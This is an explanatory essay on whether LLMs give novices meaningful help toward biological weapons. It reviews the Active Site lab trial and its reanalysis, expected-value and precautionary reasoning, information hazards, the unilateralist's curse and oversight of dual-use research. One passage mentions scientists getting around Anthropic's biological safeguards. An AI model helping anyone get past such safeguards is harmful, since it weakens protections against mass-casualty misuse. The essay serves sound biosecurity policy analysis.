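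The internet group had plenty of time to catch up, since its members could spend 156 hours searching, watching videos and learning from failed attempts. In the computer-based study, LLMs made no clear difference on one long virology task for which the researchers had given both groups the key scientific paper. People with only the internet scored 58% and those with LLMs scored 53%. The researchers suspect that providing the paper removed the need to search for information, where LLMs would have helped most. The result supports the argument that the knowledge was already publicly available, at least to people who have found the right document. But it was only one task, and the researchers had accidentally left out part of the instructions.

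Incorrect advice is also a bigger setback in a laboratory than on a test, because an experiment based on it may waste several days. Novices are poor at spotting it. When people with LLMs in the computer-based study were completely confident in an answer, they were right only about 45% of the time.

The laboratory participants seem to have noticed these problems. Between the second and eighth weeks, LLM users came to find the models less helpful, while people without LLMs became more convinced that the models would have helped them. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single LLM, perhaps because a video can demonstrate a physical technique.

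### What the laboratory notebooks showed

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans reanalysed the Active Site trial in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (SecureBio and RAND, November 2026), using chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks to examine how often incorrect advice was to blame. They concentrated on the second core task, the only one in which the LLM group had a lower success rate than the internet group.

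Before starting the practical work on this task, participants had to choose a suitable combination of materials and a method. They could do this entirely on a computer, so LLMs should have been well suited to helping. In the original analysis, 56 of the 60 LLM users who requested materials had chosen correctly. Only 12 of them went on to succeed, so a lack of practical skill looked like the main obstacle.

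But many of those 56 people had requested several items, only some of which were right. When Rodriguez and colleagues checked what people had actually used in their final attempts, they got a different picture:

| Stage reached in the second core task | People in the LLM group |
|---|---|
| Started the trial | 77 |
| Requested materials | 60 |
| Used a correct combination of materials | 33 |
| Also used a suitable method | 29 |
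| Succeeded | 12 |

Only 29 of the 56 people had a workable plan, and 12 of them succeeded, a success rate of 41% for the practical part of the task. If all 56 had started with a workable plan and the same 12 had succeeded, the rate would have been 21%. Incorrect advice from the LLMs therefore explains part of the disappointing result.

Practical difficulties still mattered, since 17 of the 29 people with a workable plan failed. The 41% success rate in this group may overstate how well the others would have done with better advice, because people who could get a good plan out of an LLM, or recognise a bad one, may have been better at the practical work too.

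A rough calculation suggests that better advice from the model could have produced a noticeable benefit. If all 60 people who requested materials had used a workable plan and 41% of them had succeeded, about 25 of the 77 LLM users (32%) would have completed the task, compared with 18% of the internet group. This estimate is probably optimistic, and it covers only one of the three core tasks.

Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants. The newer models also cope better with poorly worded questions, which matters for novices, who often don't know the right terms. This is good evidence that a repeat of the trial could have a different result, but it doesn't show how different the result might be, because novices did not try the new advice in a laboratory.

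SecureBio had argued nine days earlier that laboratory inexperience is a weak barrier, and Nelly Mak co-wrote both pieces. Readers might therefore be cautious about the interpretation, although the counts come from notebooks participants kept during the trial.

### What kind of trial would settle the matter

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a comparable laboratory trial with newer models. In its September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic judges, with some uncertainty, that the model could "meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background" make a known weapon.

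After seeing the 2025 results, the forecasters surveyed by Parry and colleagues expected only a small change if Active Site repeated the trial in 2026. Their median prediction was that 7% of the LLM group would complete the core sequence. They predicted this before SecureBio and RAND published their reanalysis, so they didn't know how much of the failure came from mistakes that newer models avoid.

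Repeating the trial at the same size, with about 76 people in each group, would show whether current models provide a very large benefit. If 25% of the LLM group and 5% of the internet group completed the sequence, the trial would almost certainly detect the difference. The forecasters said this result would raise their median estimate of the chance of a major human-caused outbreak from 0.3% to 0.7%.

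Detecting smaller effects would require many more people. If about 6.6% of the internet group again completed the sequence, researchers would need roughly 300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, and more than 1,000 in each to detect a 1.4-fold increase in the completion rate. By these approximate calculations, another trial of 153 people could again leave a moderate benefit uncertain.

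Researchers could also change the tasks or allow more time so that more people finish. Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend the opposite, a task that almost nobody can complete with the internet alone. This can work if the internet group's success rate is close to zero. In a trial the size of Active Site's, five successes with LLMs and none without would have been statistically significant. The actual trial was hard enough that few people succeeded, but five people in the internet group did.

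Romero-Severson and colleagues also doubt that statistical significance is the right goal, because people's ability and motivation vary so much. They would rather have detailed observations of where people succeed and fail. Such records can't replace a comparison group, but they can be useful. In the SecureBio and RAND reanalysis, the notebooks showed a problem that wasn't visible in the success rates.

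The best design would probably compare three groups: one with the internet alone, one with current LLMs, and one with the same LLMs and much more training in using them. In the Active Site trial, 40% of the LLM group never uploaded an image, although a photograph might have helped a model identify a problem. Heavier use did not predict success on the first core task, so it isn't clear that more training would help. The third group would show whether the models or the way people used them limited the participants' performance.

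Ideally, a trial would also include people with some laboratory experience. They have less to learn than novices and may be better at recognising incorrect advice, so LLMs might bring them closer to being able to cause harm. Active Site supplied the laboratory and materials and split the work into separate tasks, so its trial didn't test whether someone could organise a whole project. Researchers could link more of the stages while still using harmless substitutes.

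Researchers will have to repeat such trials as new models come out. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, published lessons from one of the trial's co-authors, who noted that companies released four new frontier models while it was running and proposed a new trial about every six months. The first trial cost $1.9 million, comparable to the cost of some major biology benchmarks, but it took four people more than a year of dedicated work. METR considers a shortage of skilled staff a bigger obstacle than money.

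Under this proposal, companies would keep releasing models between trials and strengthen their safeguards if a later trial found a serious problem. The co-author accepts that this would not work for irreversible releases, including those of open-weight models.

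## How much evidence should justify restricting knowledge

In the Active Site trial, LLMs gave novices little measurable help in the laboratory, but the trial was too small to rule out a dangerous amount of help. Careful readers can accept both points and still disagree about restrictions, because they disagree about who bears the burden of proof when evidence is limited. Some see no case for restrictions, while others want them until a larger trial rules out a dangerous amount of help.

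The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments. If they act too early, they may entrench measures that don't work, but if they wait for conclusive data, they may leave people exposed to serious harm. Some people in the biorisk debate respond by weighing estimates of the possible harms and benefits. Others would take precautions as soon as a threat is credible, and a third group would leave knowledge open until someone shows that it causes harm.

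### Multiplying harms by their chances

In *An Expected-Value Approach to the Dual-Use Problem* (2013), the philosopher Thomas Douglas imagines a scientist deciding whether to start a risky influenza project. The project has a 50% chance of leading to a vaccine that saves 5,000 lives, and a 5% chance of enabling an attack that kills 100,000 people. Its expected value is the sum of the outcomes, each multiplied by its probability:

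0.5 × 5,000 − 0.05 × 100,000 = −2,500

On average, the project would lead to the loss of 2,500 lives, so by this standard the scientist should abandon it, even though there is a 95% chance that no attack would follow.

This reasoning explains why someone can think a chatbot is very unlikely to cause a pandemic and still want to restrict it. If the harm is large enough, a small probability is enough to justify restriction.

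One objection is that Douglas made up the probabilities, and anyone applying the method to a real case would have to do much the same. If the chance of an attack were 2%, the same project would save 500 lives on average and the scientist should go ahead. Nobody has a long enough record of past attacks to distinguish 2% from 5%. The problem gets worse as the imagined harm grows. A one-in-a-million chance of killing a billion people comes to 1,000 expected deaths, and a one-in-100,000 chance comes to 10,000, but nobody could distinguish these chances using the available evidence.

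Asking many knowledgeable people can make risk estimates less arbitrary. For *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters. It asked them to estimate the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, and how that chance would change if LLMs gained certain capabilities or if governments and companies took certain protective measures. The median expert's estimate rose from 0.3% to 1.5% on the assumption that LLMs had gained several capabilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test.

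An increase of 1.2 percentage points means at least 1,200 more expected deaths a year, since the question covered only epidemics that kill more than 100,000 people. Righetti estimated many more deaths from a similar increase in probability. In Righetti's model, AI raises the share of science and engineering graduates who could make a dangerous pathogen by ten percentage points and also helps them plan an attack. The yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker rises from 0.15% to 1.0%, which Righetti equates to 12,000 more expected deaths a year, or a cost of about $100 billion.

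Righetti's figures imply that such an epidemic would kill about 1.4 million people on average. Most of the tenfold gap between 1,200 and 12,000 therefore comes from the assumed size of the epidemic rather than its probability. The similar probabilities are less reassuring than they look, because Righetti also drew partly on expert judgement.

Expert judgement has its own problems. In the survey about the Active Site trial, virologists predicted the result less accurately than generalists did. Parry and colleagues also found that forecasts of a major outbreak converged after people saw the trial's results and each other's answers, probably because they learned something and also because they didn't want to be outliers.

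Douglas accepts that the probabilities are uncertain and that people are biased when they estimate them. The direction of the bias is unclear, because people tend to exaggerate dangers that come easily to mind, as pandemics now do, but also tend to underrate harms that affect very large numbers of people. Douglas therefore treats the calculation as an imperfect guide that doesn't settle the decision. Deciding by intuition doesn't avoid the difficulty, since anyone who releases or restricts a model has implicitly judged the risk. Writing down the numbers at least lets other people see where they disagree.

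This is a good reason to do the calculation, but not to trust a recommendation that a small change in one guess would reverse. For an LLM, the comparison must also account for attacks that would have happened without the model, as the marginal-risk formula does, and this adds another uncertain number.

### Precaution against a credible threat

The precautionary principle comes from environmental policy, where critics complained that regulators ignored any harm that nobody had established with full scientific certainty. In *On the Dual Uses of Science and Ethics* (2013), the philosopher Steve Clarke notes that at least 20 versions exist, and that they ask for very different things:

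- The Rio Declaration of 1992 holds that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage.
- The Wingspread Statement of 1998 puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to carry out the risky activity.
- A declaration from a 1994 conference on the North Sea and other European waters would stop an activity on "even a small amount of doubt" about its safety, if the worst case is serious enough.

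Frida Kuhlau and three colleagues adapted the precautionary principle to dual-use life science in the journal *Bioethics* in 2011. Their version applies when there is "serious and credible concern" that legitimate biological materials, technology or knowledge could threaten human health and security. The scientific community is then "obliged to develop, implement and adhere to precautious measures", even if the threat is unproven. Germany's national ethics council, the Deutscher Ethikrat, also discusses the principle as a way of dealing with uncertainty in its opinion on biosecurity.

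Clarke found the version by Kuhlau and colleagues too vague to apply. It might mean only that serious risks call for serious remedies, which ordinary cost-benefit analysis already implies, or it might be a reminder to scientists not to overlook security risks. Clarke doubted that scientists needed the reminder, but mentioned Douglas's suggestion that they might, because they have traditionally denied responsibility for what others do with their findings.

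The principle might also mean that research must wait until scientists have met every concern, however valuable the work. Clarke objects mainly to this strong reading. If researchers give up on a vaccine because someone could misuse the work, people will go on dying of the disease. A principle forbidding any course that could cause serious harm would therefore forbid both doing the research and not doing it. The same problem arises with chatbots, since answering every question about viruses might help an attacker, while refusing them all might slow down the people developing a cure.

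People often don't notice this because they look at one danger at a time. Clarke's example is that many Americans drove instead of flying after the September 11 attacks. By one estimate, this led to about 350 extra road deaths in the last three months of 2001, more than the 266 passengers and crew who died on the four hijacked planes.

The objection defeats the strong reading, but Kuhlau and colleagues probably did not intend that reading. They required the threat to be credible and wanted the principle applied flexibly and according to context. A "precautious measure" could be a review or a filter instead of a ban. But they do not say how burdensome a measure can be before it stops being worthwhile, and deciding that requires estimating the benefits and harms again. The principle can still determine who must produce the evidence, as the Wingspread Statement does.

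### Openness until someone shows harm

The default in scientific publishing has long been openness. According to David Resnik, a bioethicist who contributed to the same 2013 collection, many governments, including the US government, have had an official policy since the 1980s of not interfering with the publication of unclassified research. Defenders of this policy argue that science depends on people sharing and criticising each other's work. The damage restrictions do to this is hard to see, because nobody can point to a treatment that a discouraged researcher never developed.

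Douglas mentions a rule of thumb for applying such a presumption: unless there is "a clear and present risk of misuse", scientists should proceed as if there were no risk. Douglas presents it as a way to save effort, with full calculations kept for hard cases. The rule also prevents anyone from blocking useful work merely by describing a frightening possibility. Many who say that pathogen knowledge was already public reason similarly about LLMs.

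Harm from a pandemic becomes visible only once the pandemic has begun, and years without an attack are weak evidence about the risk. If the chance of a major human-caused epidemic were 1.5% a year, as the median expert predicted for much more capable LLMs, there would still be an 86% chance of getting through ten years without one. At 0.3% a year, the chance would be 97%. Ten years without such an epidemic would therefore do little to show which estimate was more accurate.

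Restricting knowledge only after harm has been demonstrated would require evidence that nobody can safely or lawfully produce. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains that a study of how far AI helps people make weapons could violate national security laws or the treaties banning biological and chemical weapons, and that publishing the results could itself be dangerous. Much of the relevant data is also classified. Researchers therefore test people on harmless tasks that resemble the dangerous ones, and critics can always reply that the real task would have been harder.

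A more reasonable standard of evidence would accept trials with harmless substitutes for pathogens, so that a clear result could justify restrictions before anyone got hurt. This standard works best where mistakes can be reversed, so it is less suited to open-weight models, which developers cannot recall after release.

### What two expert reports concluded

The US National Academies examined biological design tools in *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025). Fuller (2025) reports in *AI Tools Can Enhance U.S. Biosecurity* that the Department of Defense sponsored the study and that one of the committee's two chairs was Michael Imperiale, who had complained a decade earlier that the concept of dual use was failing. The committee reviewed the literature and heard from experts, including at three public meetings in 2024. It used no classified information and did not intend its work as a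 threat assessment.

The National Academies committee concluded that existing tools could design toxins, though these would probably threaten people only locally. The tools had limited ability to help modify a pathogen, and none could design a new virus from scratch. Physically producing any design remained a major obstacle. The committee also noted a "distinct lack of empirical data" on the risks of these tools.

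 on the risks of these tools.

The committee proposed an "if-then" strategy rather than restrictions based on what tools might do later. Agencies would watch for particular datasets and capabilities, such as a model that can predictably generate a new virus able to replicate, and assess the risk when one appears. This keeps a presumption of openness but specifies in advance what evidence would prompt a review, so the review can happen before an attack.

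The finding about new viruses was out of date in less than a year. By then, the International AI Safety Report had described work in which a biological model generated a significantly modified virus from scratch, although the virus infects bacteria, not people. An if-then strategy is useful only if agencies can respond that quickly.

The National Academies committee placed general-purpose LLMs outside its scope and considered them only as possible future assistants for using specialised tools. People nonetheless sometimes cite its work as reassurance about chatbots.

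The International AI Safety Report covers chatbots and draws on evidence published before December 2025. More than 100 independent experts contributed, including nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations. They found that leading models matched or exceeded experts on many relevant tests, but that "substantial uncertainty" remained about the effect on actual risk, because making a weapon still requires equipment, materials and practical work. They wrote before Active Site published its results, and they called for larger studies.

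The report's contributors gave no overall probability. A survey can record that one expert puts the risk ten times higher than another does, but a jointly written report needs wording that most of its contributors can accept. The phrase "substantial uncertainty" is accurate, and it can be quoted by people who favour either precaution or openness.

### Safeguards without proof of danger

AI companies had to decide before any of this was settled. Anthropic's policy requires stronger safeguards if a model reaches a capability threshold, or if the company has not yet determined that the model is far enough below one. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with these safeguards in May 2025, before determining whether the model needed them. The safeguards are meant to make catastrophic misuse harder and to prevent theft of the model's weights. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025)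 explains that the company began preparing them for future models, although its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not require them.

OpenAI made a similar decision that year when it treated ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 Thinking as highly capable in biology and activated the matching safeguards. It called this a "precautionary approach" because it lacked "definitive evidence". Google DeepMind added protections after its Gemini 2.5 Deep Think model triggered an early warning for chemical and biological risk.

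These decisions resemble the Wingspread Statement more than the strong version of precaution. The developer has to show that a model is safe enough to go without extra safeguards, but uncertainty doesn't prevent its release. Filters deprive society of much less than withholding a useful model does, so weaker evidence can justify them. They can still hinder legitimate research, though. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* mentions people who got around Anthropic's biological safeguards. In September 2026, the company described them as "working scientists" and did not assert that they meant any harm.

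Anthropic tightened its biological safeguards again in 2026. By that September it had tentatively judged that its newest model could give meaningful help, so it was no longer relying only on risks it couldn't rule out.

Most developers of biological design tools have taken no comparable steps. The International AI Safety Report cites a survey which found that only 3% of 375 such tools had any safeguards. Developers therefore apply a form of precaution to the leading chatbots, while most specialised tools are open by default. This difference seems to have arisen from separate decisions by many developers and not from any agreed standard of evidence, though it could be defended on the grounds that the specialised tools are harder for novices to use.

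### Whose interests the warnings serve

Critics accuse AI companies of warning about their own products out of self-interest. When a company warns that its chatbot might help someone make a weapon, it also advertises how capable the chatbot is. Warnings may also lead to rules that only large companies can afford to follow, or that prevent competitors from releasing open-weight models.

The companies also produce much of the evidence. The International AI Safety Report relies on Anthropic's own trial of its Claude models for the claim that LLMs can substantially help people with tasks related to acquiring a biological weapon. The report's graph comparing models with experts uses data from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Independent experts reviewed this material.

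One reply is that commercial interests mostly push companies to play risks down. The philosopher Seumas Miller, in *On the Dual Uses of Science and Ethics*, argued that a firm facing fierce competition may weigh profit too heavily when deciding whether to run a dangerous experiment, especially if it expects a less scrupulous rival to go ahead. Miller was writing about research in general, well before chatbots, but AI companies face the same pressure. A company that cared only about sales would presumably not refuse legitimate questions about viruses from paying scientists.

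Both incentives are probably real, and neither shows whether a particular warning is true. A company risks little by issuing a warning, so the warning is weak evidence even of what the company believes. Safeguards that drive away customers are better evidence of sincerity, but sincere people can still misjudge a risk. Having outsiders repeat the tests is more useful than guessing at motives. AI companies helped pay for the Active Site trial through their industry body, and the trial's main result was much less alarming than a company looking for publicity would have wanted.

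## Whether rules for publishing hazardous information fit a machine that answers questions

People can use a standard of evidence to decide when to restrict knowledge, but they still have to decide which knowledge to restrict and how. Philosophers and biosecurity researchers worked on those decisions for years before ChatGPT. They mostly had scientific papers in mind, which some people write, others review, and everyone then reads in the same form.

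### How true information can cause harm

In *Information Hazards*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011) developed the concept of an information hazard, the kind of risk that worried the H5N1 reviewers. The concept covers only true information, so it excludes the health misinformation that LLMs can write.

Bostrom listed many kinds of information hazard. Four of them matter most for pathogens:

- A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen.
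- An idea hazard comes from a general idea, because a capable reader can work out the details. Sometimes it is enough to show that a thing is possible, as with the first nuclear bomb.
- An attention hazard comes from pointing out a particularly potent idea, even if it is already public. Attackers have countless options and may not know which would work best, so a pointer saves them a long search.
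- A template hazard comes from an example that others can copy, such as a bad role model or a way of organising work that nobody has written down.

The attention hazard is a partial answer to the claim that pathogen knowledge was already public. Repeating a public fact can add to the risk if it singles that fact out from thousands of others. But the concept doesn't show how large the added risk is. Bostrom did not try to estimate how common or serious these harms are, or to weigh them against the benefits of information. He thought that in many cases the best response to a hazard is to ignore it.

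### Mousepox and botulinum toxin H

Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018), in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, made three recommendations for biologists:

1. Anticipate the hazard before doing the work.
2. Consider how much the information would help good and bad actors.
3. Disclose it in the way that most disadvantages bad actors compared with good ones.

They thought the decision to share a finding should also depend on who might use it, so it was a mistake to treat it only as a choice between openness and secrecy. If the only likely attackers are a few sophisticated states, scientists can share a result that is easy to discover, since those states probably know it already. Sharing the same result is riskier when there are many unsophisticated attackers, because most of them might be unable to discover it alone.

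Their first case dates from 2001, when Australian researchers trying to control mouse populations published a study of an altered mousepox virus that killed even vaccinated mice. Mousepox doesn't cause disease in people, but it is related to smallpox, and readers worried that someone might use the finding to make smallpox that could overcome the human vaccine.

The Australian government favoured publication, largely because another team might otherwise make a similar change to a contagious virus without realising the danger. Critics thought the paper could only endanger society. Some experts considered it a service, because it showed that a vaccine alone might not be enough and prompted work on drugs against smallpox. Scientists from the same institution said the result was predictable and nobody should have attempted the experiment. If the result was predictable, the researchers could have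 discussed the risk before there was a result to publish or leak.

Another of their cases began in 2013, when researchers reported a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins apparently could not neutralise. The researchers asked to publish without releasing its genetic sequence, and the journal agreed because no treatment was available.

The main reason for the secrecy was the claim that no existing antitoxin worked. Secrecy seemed responsible, but it also limited the number of laboratories that could develop a treatment or check the claim. When other laboratories eventually received samples, they found that an existing antitoxin did work.

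Lewis and colleagues compared the worst outcomes. The toxin might have become a weapon of terror, but it was unlikely to cause a global catastrophe, so they leaned towards at least limited disclosure. Vaccine-resistant smallpox could threaten civilisation, so they thought the case for publishing the mousepox study had to be stronger.

This comparison is sensible, but it benefits from hindsight. Lewis and colleagues also say that uncertainty about a hazard is usually a reason for caution, and the toxin's discoverers were being cautious. They add that information which clarifies the hazard is very valuable, but this conflicts with the advice to be cautious when scientists can clarify a hazard only by sharing the material that might be dangerous.

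### Why the most optimistic scientist decides for everyone

The same advisory board reviewed both papers in the H5N1 dispute. Often, though, several teams make similar discoveries, and each can publish without asking the others. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows that this independence leads to too much publication even if everyone means well.

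Suppose four laboratories make the same discovery, and each will publish if it thinks this would do more good than harm. The true net benefit of publishing is −1 on some scale, so none of them should. Each laboratory estimates this value with some random error, and the estimates might be −1.9, −1.2, −0.7 and +0.3. The average is about −0.9, which is nearly right, but the fourth laboratory publishes because its own estimate is positive, and one laboratory is enough to make the discovery public.

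If the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, each laboratory has about a 16% chance of wrongly concluding that it should publish. The chance that at least one of N laboratories makes this mistake is:

P = 1 − (1 − 0.16)ᴺ

The chance of a mistaken publication is 16% with one laboratory, about 50% with four and more than 80% with ten. Adding scientists raises this chance even if they are all careful and well-meaning.

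Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg propose a "principle of conformity", under which people in this position should be less willing to act alone. They could share their reasoning, hold a vote or defer to an institution. For example, a group of journals agreed in the early 2000s to screen papers for material especially open to misuse.

People who can't communicate can still discount their own optimism. In one version of the model, four laboratories get the best results on average if each publishes only when its estimate is above 1, rather than 0. In the example, this reduces the chance of a mistaken publication from 50% to about 9%. A discovery with a true value of +1 would still be published about 94% of the time, because only one laboratory has to publish it. Caution can therefore prevent many mistakes while withholding few beneficial discoveries, at least if everyone follows the same rule and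 harmful and beneficial discoveries are equally common.

One objection is that progress often depends on people who defy their peers. Bostrom and colleagues discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War, although most others with access would presumably have voted against it. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember unilateral successes better than failures, and that the vote could include people without access. The second reply makes the principle more attractive but much less definite, because the result depends on who gets a vote.

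Two forum essays also question how people use the unilateralist's curse. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* observes that people tend to bring it up when they want to stop someone else from acting. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* objects to treating the curse as a flaw in all collective action, since people who allow for their own fallibility will act more cautiously.

### An ethics of knowledge and the case for free inquiry

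Douglas and Savulescu (2010), in *Synthetic biology and the ethics of knowledge*, imagined a biologist who has found a cheap way to make synthetic viruses. Publishing the method could bring treatments to poor countries but also help terrorists. Douglas and Savulescu thought most bioethicists would be unprepared to advise the biologist, because research ethics had mainly dealt with how scientists conduct their studies, and seldom with whether they should produce or spread the resulting knowledge. They called for an "ethics of knowledge" that would address this question.

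One of the three objections Douglas and Savulescu consider is that society should leave science alone and prevent misuse later on. They reply that this may not always be possible, as nuclear weapons showed. Another is that scientists are not responsible for what other people do with their findings. In response, they distinguish blame from wrongness. Even if nobody could blame a scientist for an attack, enabling it might still have been wrong. This distinction also applies to AI developers, who can reasonably say that they did not intend an attack but still have to decide whether to release a model that would make one easier.

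The third objection is that knowledge is valuable in itself. Douglas and Savulescu ask readers to imagine knowledge that would make it cheap and easy to destroy humanity. The intrinsic value of that knowledge couldn't outweigh the risk, so the value of knowledge can't always take priority.

This example refutes the absolute version of the claim, but defenders of free inquiry can accept that some truths are dangerous and still distrust anyone with the power to suppress them. Pierce (2012), in *Whose ethics of knowledge?*, asked who would decide, in whose interests, and whether the exercise would work. Pierce warned that putting an ethics of knowledge into practice could be "as alarming as what it seeks to prevent".

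Bostrom quotes a similar warning from Arthur Kantrowitz, who wrote that people with access to secrets gain status and power from them. They therefore have a reason to see publication as dangerous. Bostrom also describes a "norm hazard", the risk that convenient exceptions will erode the fragile habit of seeking and reporting the truth. This risk may be the best argument for near-absolute openness, and one can make that argument while accepting that openness will sometimes do harm.

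These objections are stronger against broad or secret powers to restrict research than against a journal that withholds one sequence and explains why, although the botulinum case shows that even this can go wrong. Kurtoğlu and colleagues report that dual use and open access have become established topics in bioethics since Douglas and Savulescu wrote about the subject.

### No single publication and no editor

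The H5N1 reviewers could read two manuscripts and argue about particular passages. An LLM's developer decides whether to release the model, but nobody can read everything it will write beforehand, because it generates each answer when someone asks a question.

Developers can still follow the advice to anticipate hazards by choosing training data carefully and testing a model before release. They can learn that it is good at solving virology problems in general, but they can't foresee each answer. A biologist who consults a friend about a discovery knows what the discovery is, whereas when an LLM gives a dangerous answer, there may be nobody at the company who knows it exists.

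Much of the biological information LLMs provide comes from papers that editors approved for a different set of readers. Lewis and colleagues mention "security by obscurity" as one way to limit misuse, in which scientists leave dangerous implications unstated or use jargon that mainly other scientists will understand. They warned that this protection might not last as science became more accessible. An LLM can explain jargon to anyone and may spell out the implications too. A paper that was reasonably safe when only specialists could follow it may now be less safe, and the editor can't take it back.

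An editor can also remove a dangerous detail from a paper, but leaving something out of a model's training data doesn't always keep it out of the model's answers. In *Censoring chemical data to mitigate dual use risk*, Campbell, Herington and White (2026) found that models that predict the properties of molecules could still extrapolate to sensitive data left out of their training. Adding random errors to the sensitive data worked better, because it made the models' predictions in that area less accurate.

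These were small, specialised models, and they had to estimate a number, which is easier than reconstructing a missing fact. An LLM trained without virology papers would probably know much less virology, but it might still use related material to infer some of what was missing. The solution Campbell and colleagues propose also has no good equivalent in publishing, because a journal could hardly print deliberately incorrect measurements.

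A company that runs its own chatbot has an advantage over a journal because it can change the chatbot's behaviour after discovering a problem. An open-weight model is more like a printed paper, because its developer cannot change the copies people have already downloaded.

### Different answers for different people

A journal gives a virologist and a beginner the same article, and the beginner may understand very little of it. An LLM can explain the article to each of them at their own level. This makes it harder to judge how much a piece of information would help good or bad actors, because the same fact can be nearly useless to a beginner in one form and useful in another.

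Adapting answers to the user could also make the advice about disadvantaging bad actors easier to follow. Lewis and colleagues suggest verifying who has access to some information. A company could answer questions from a vaccine laboratory that it would refuse from an anonymous user, whereas an ordinary journal article is the same for every reader. But a chatbot usually has only the user's word about who is asking and why, so the company would need to check both outside the conversation.

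### Harmless facts that add up

Douglas and Savulescu predicted that dangerous biological knowledge would probably emerge through a "trickle" of ordinary papers, which someone could then piece together. Lewis and colleagues compare such knowledge to a puzzle. A piece is less hazardous when many others are still unknown, and the piece hardest to discover is the most hazardous.

Reviewers who judge papers one at a time can easily miss a dangerous combination. A thousand harmless papers form 499,500 pairs, and no editor could check them all. Until recently, the difficulty of finding and combining the right papers provided some protection. An LLM can draw on many papers in one answer, so there may be no single fact that a reviewer should have removed.

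In Bostrom's terms, an LLM that uses only public sources creates little new data hazard. It can still create a serious attention hazard by showing someone which public facts matter, and an idea hazard by combining those facts in a way nobody has published. Template hazards are harder to judge. An LLM can describe how an expert works but can't demonstrate a physical skill. Even so, an assistant that guided a novice for weeks might pass on some of an expert's habits.

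The list of facts that editors should withhold is therefore less useful for LLMs than the general advice to consider what the information adds and for whom. Developers have to apply that advice to whole conversations and kinds of help, which takes much more judgement than deleting a genetic sequence from a paper. They will mistakenly block some harmless requests and allow some dangerous ones.

### Several developers, one permissive release

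The unilateralist's curse applies to AI developers too. If one company's model refuses a question and another's answers it, the more permissive company determines what people can find out. One mistaken release of an open-weight model can make hazardous information permanently available, however cautious other developers are.

The original model assumes independent errors, but AI companies read the same research and use many of the same tests, so ten companies might provide only two or three independent judgements. This makes it less likely that one of them will be unusually optimistic, but a vote among them might not correct a shared mistake.

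The model also assumes that everyone acts for the common good. A company has a commercial reason to release its product, which may lead it to overestimate the value of doing so. Suppose each of the four laboratories in the example overestimates the value of publishing by half a point on average. The chance that a given laboratory wrongly publishes rises from 16% to about 31%, and the chance that at least one does so rises from 50% to about 77%. Commercial pressure could therefore raise the risk more than a few additional competitors would.

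### Whether discussing the danger adds to it

An article about AI and biological weapons may itself be an attention hazard. Al-Qaeda's deputy leader said that Western warnings drew the group's interest to such weapons. Lewis and colleagues give an older example. When countries publicly renounced biological weapons in the Geneva Protocol, Japan concluded that Western powers considered them useful, which inspired its own programme.

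Tests can create the same problem. An attacker might use a ranking of models by their knowledge of pathogens to choose one, and might learn from detailed test questions which problems experts consider important. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* acknowledges that its findings about novices are a potential attention hazard. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026), a set of 107 biosecurity tests for AI agents, makes only two examples public and describes restricting access to the full set as "accepted biosecurity research practice".

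The novice study also defends its own publication. It leaves out operational details and argues that hiding the results would make safeguards and rules harder to develop. The botulinum case supports this argument, since a frightening claim can persist longer when few people can check it.

Secrecy can also attract attention. Bostrom gives the example of *Spycatcher*, a rather dull memoir that became a bestseller after the British government tried to ban it. Lewis and colleagues warn that a late, public attempt to suppress a finding shows attackers which approach experts fear most.

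People who favour open discussion sometimes compare AI with computer security, where researchers have long argued about whether to publish weaknesses. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025) finds parallels between the two debates, including the value of outside contributions and public trust. The comparison is less reassuring for biology, because a company can often fix a software flaw within days, but developing a vaccine and giving it to billions of people takes far longer.

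General discussion of the risk probably adds very little to it now. Warnings about AI and biological weapons have appeared in many headlines since 2023, so an attacker could get the idea of using a chatbot without reading a bioethics journal. But a list of the most dangerous public facts would save an attacker the work of finding them. There are good reasons to discuss the evidence openly and keep such lists private.

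This rule makes some claims hard to assess, such as SecureBio's claim about the simplest routes to serious harm. An organisation could also use security as an excuse to hide results that are merely embarrassing.

Better reporting can reduce this second problem. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) is a standard for openly reporting chemical and biological tests of AI models. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposal for AI tests in general, asks researchers to explain how they decide what to withhold and how they deal with tests that nobody reports. It also mentions cryptographic commitments. For example, researchers could publish a digital fingerprint of a confidential test plan so that a reviewer with access to the plan could later confirm it hadn't changed. The fingerprint can't show whether the plan was good, so independent experts would still have to read the confidential material.

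## Whether oversight of dual-use research should cover language models

Journals can ignore advice about hazardous information, but governments have required biologists to submit their plans for some experiments for review before they start. In *Dual Use Concerns of Generative AI and Large Language Models*, Grinbaum and Adomaitis (2023) propose extending this kind of oversight to research on powerful generative AI, including LLMs, by classifying it as dual-use research of concern (DURC).

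They argue that the definition of DURC does not exclude information technology. The wording they quote begins with "research", but the official US definition, which Salloch (2018) quotes in *The dual use of research ethics committees*, begins with "life sciences research", so covering LLMs would require a change to the rules. This is a weak objection, because the rest of the definition depends on whether people can foresee a direct and serious misuse, which reviewers can also assess for software.

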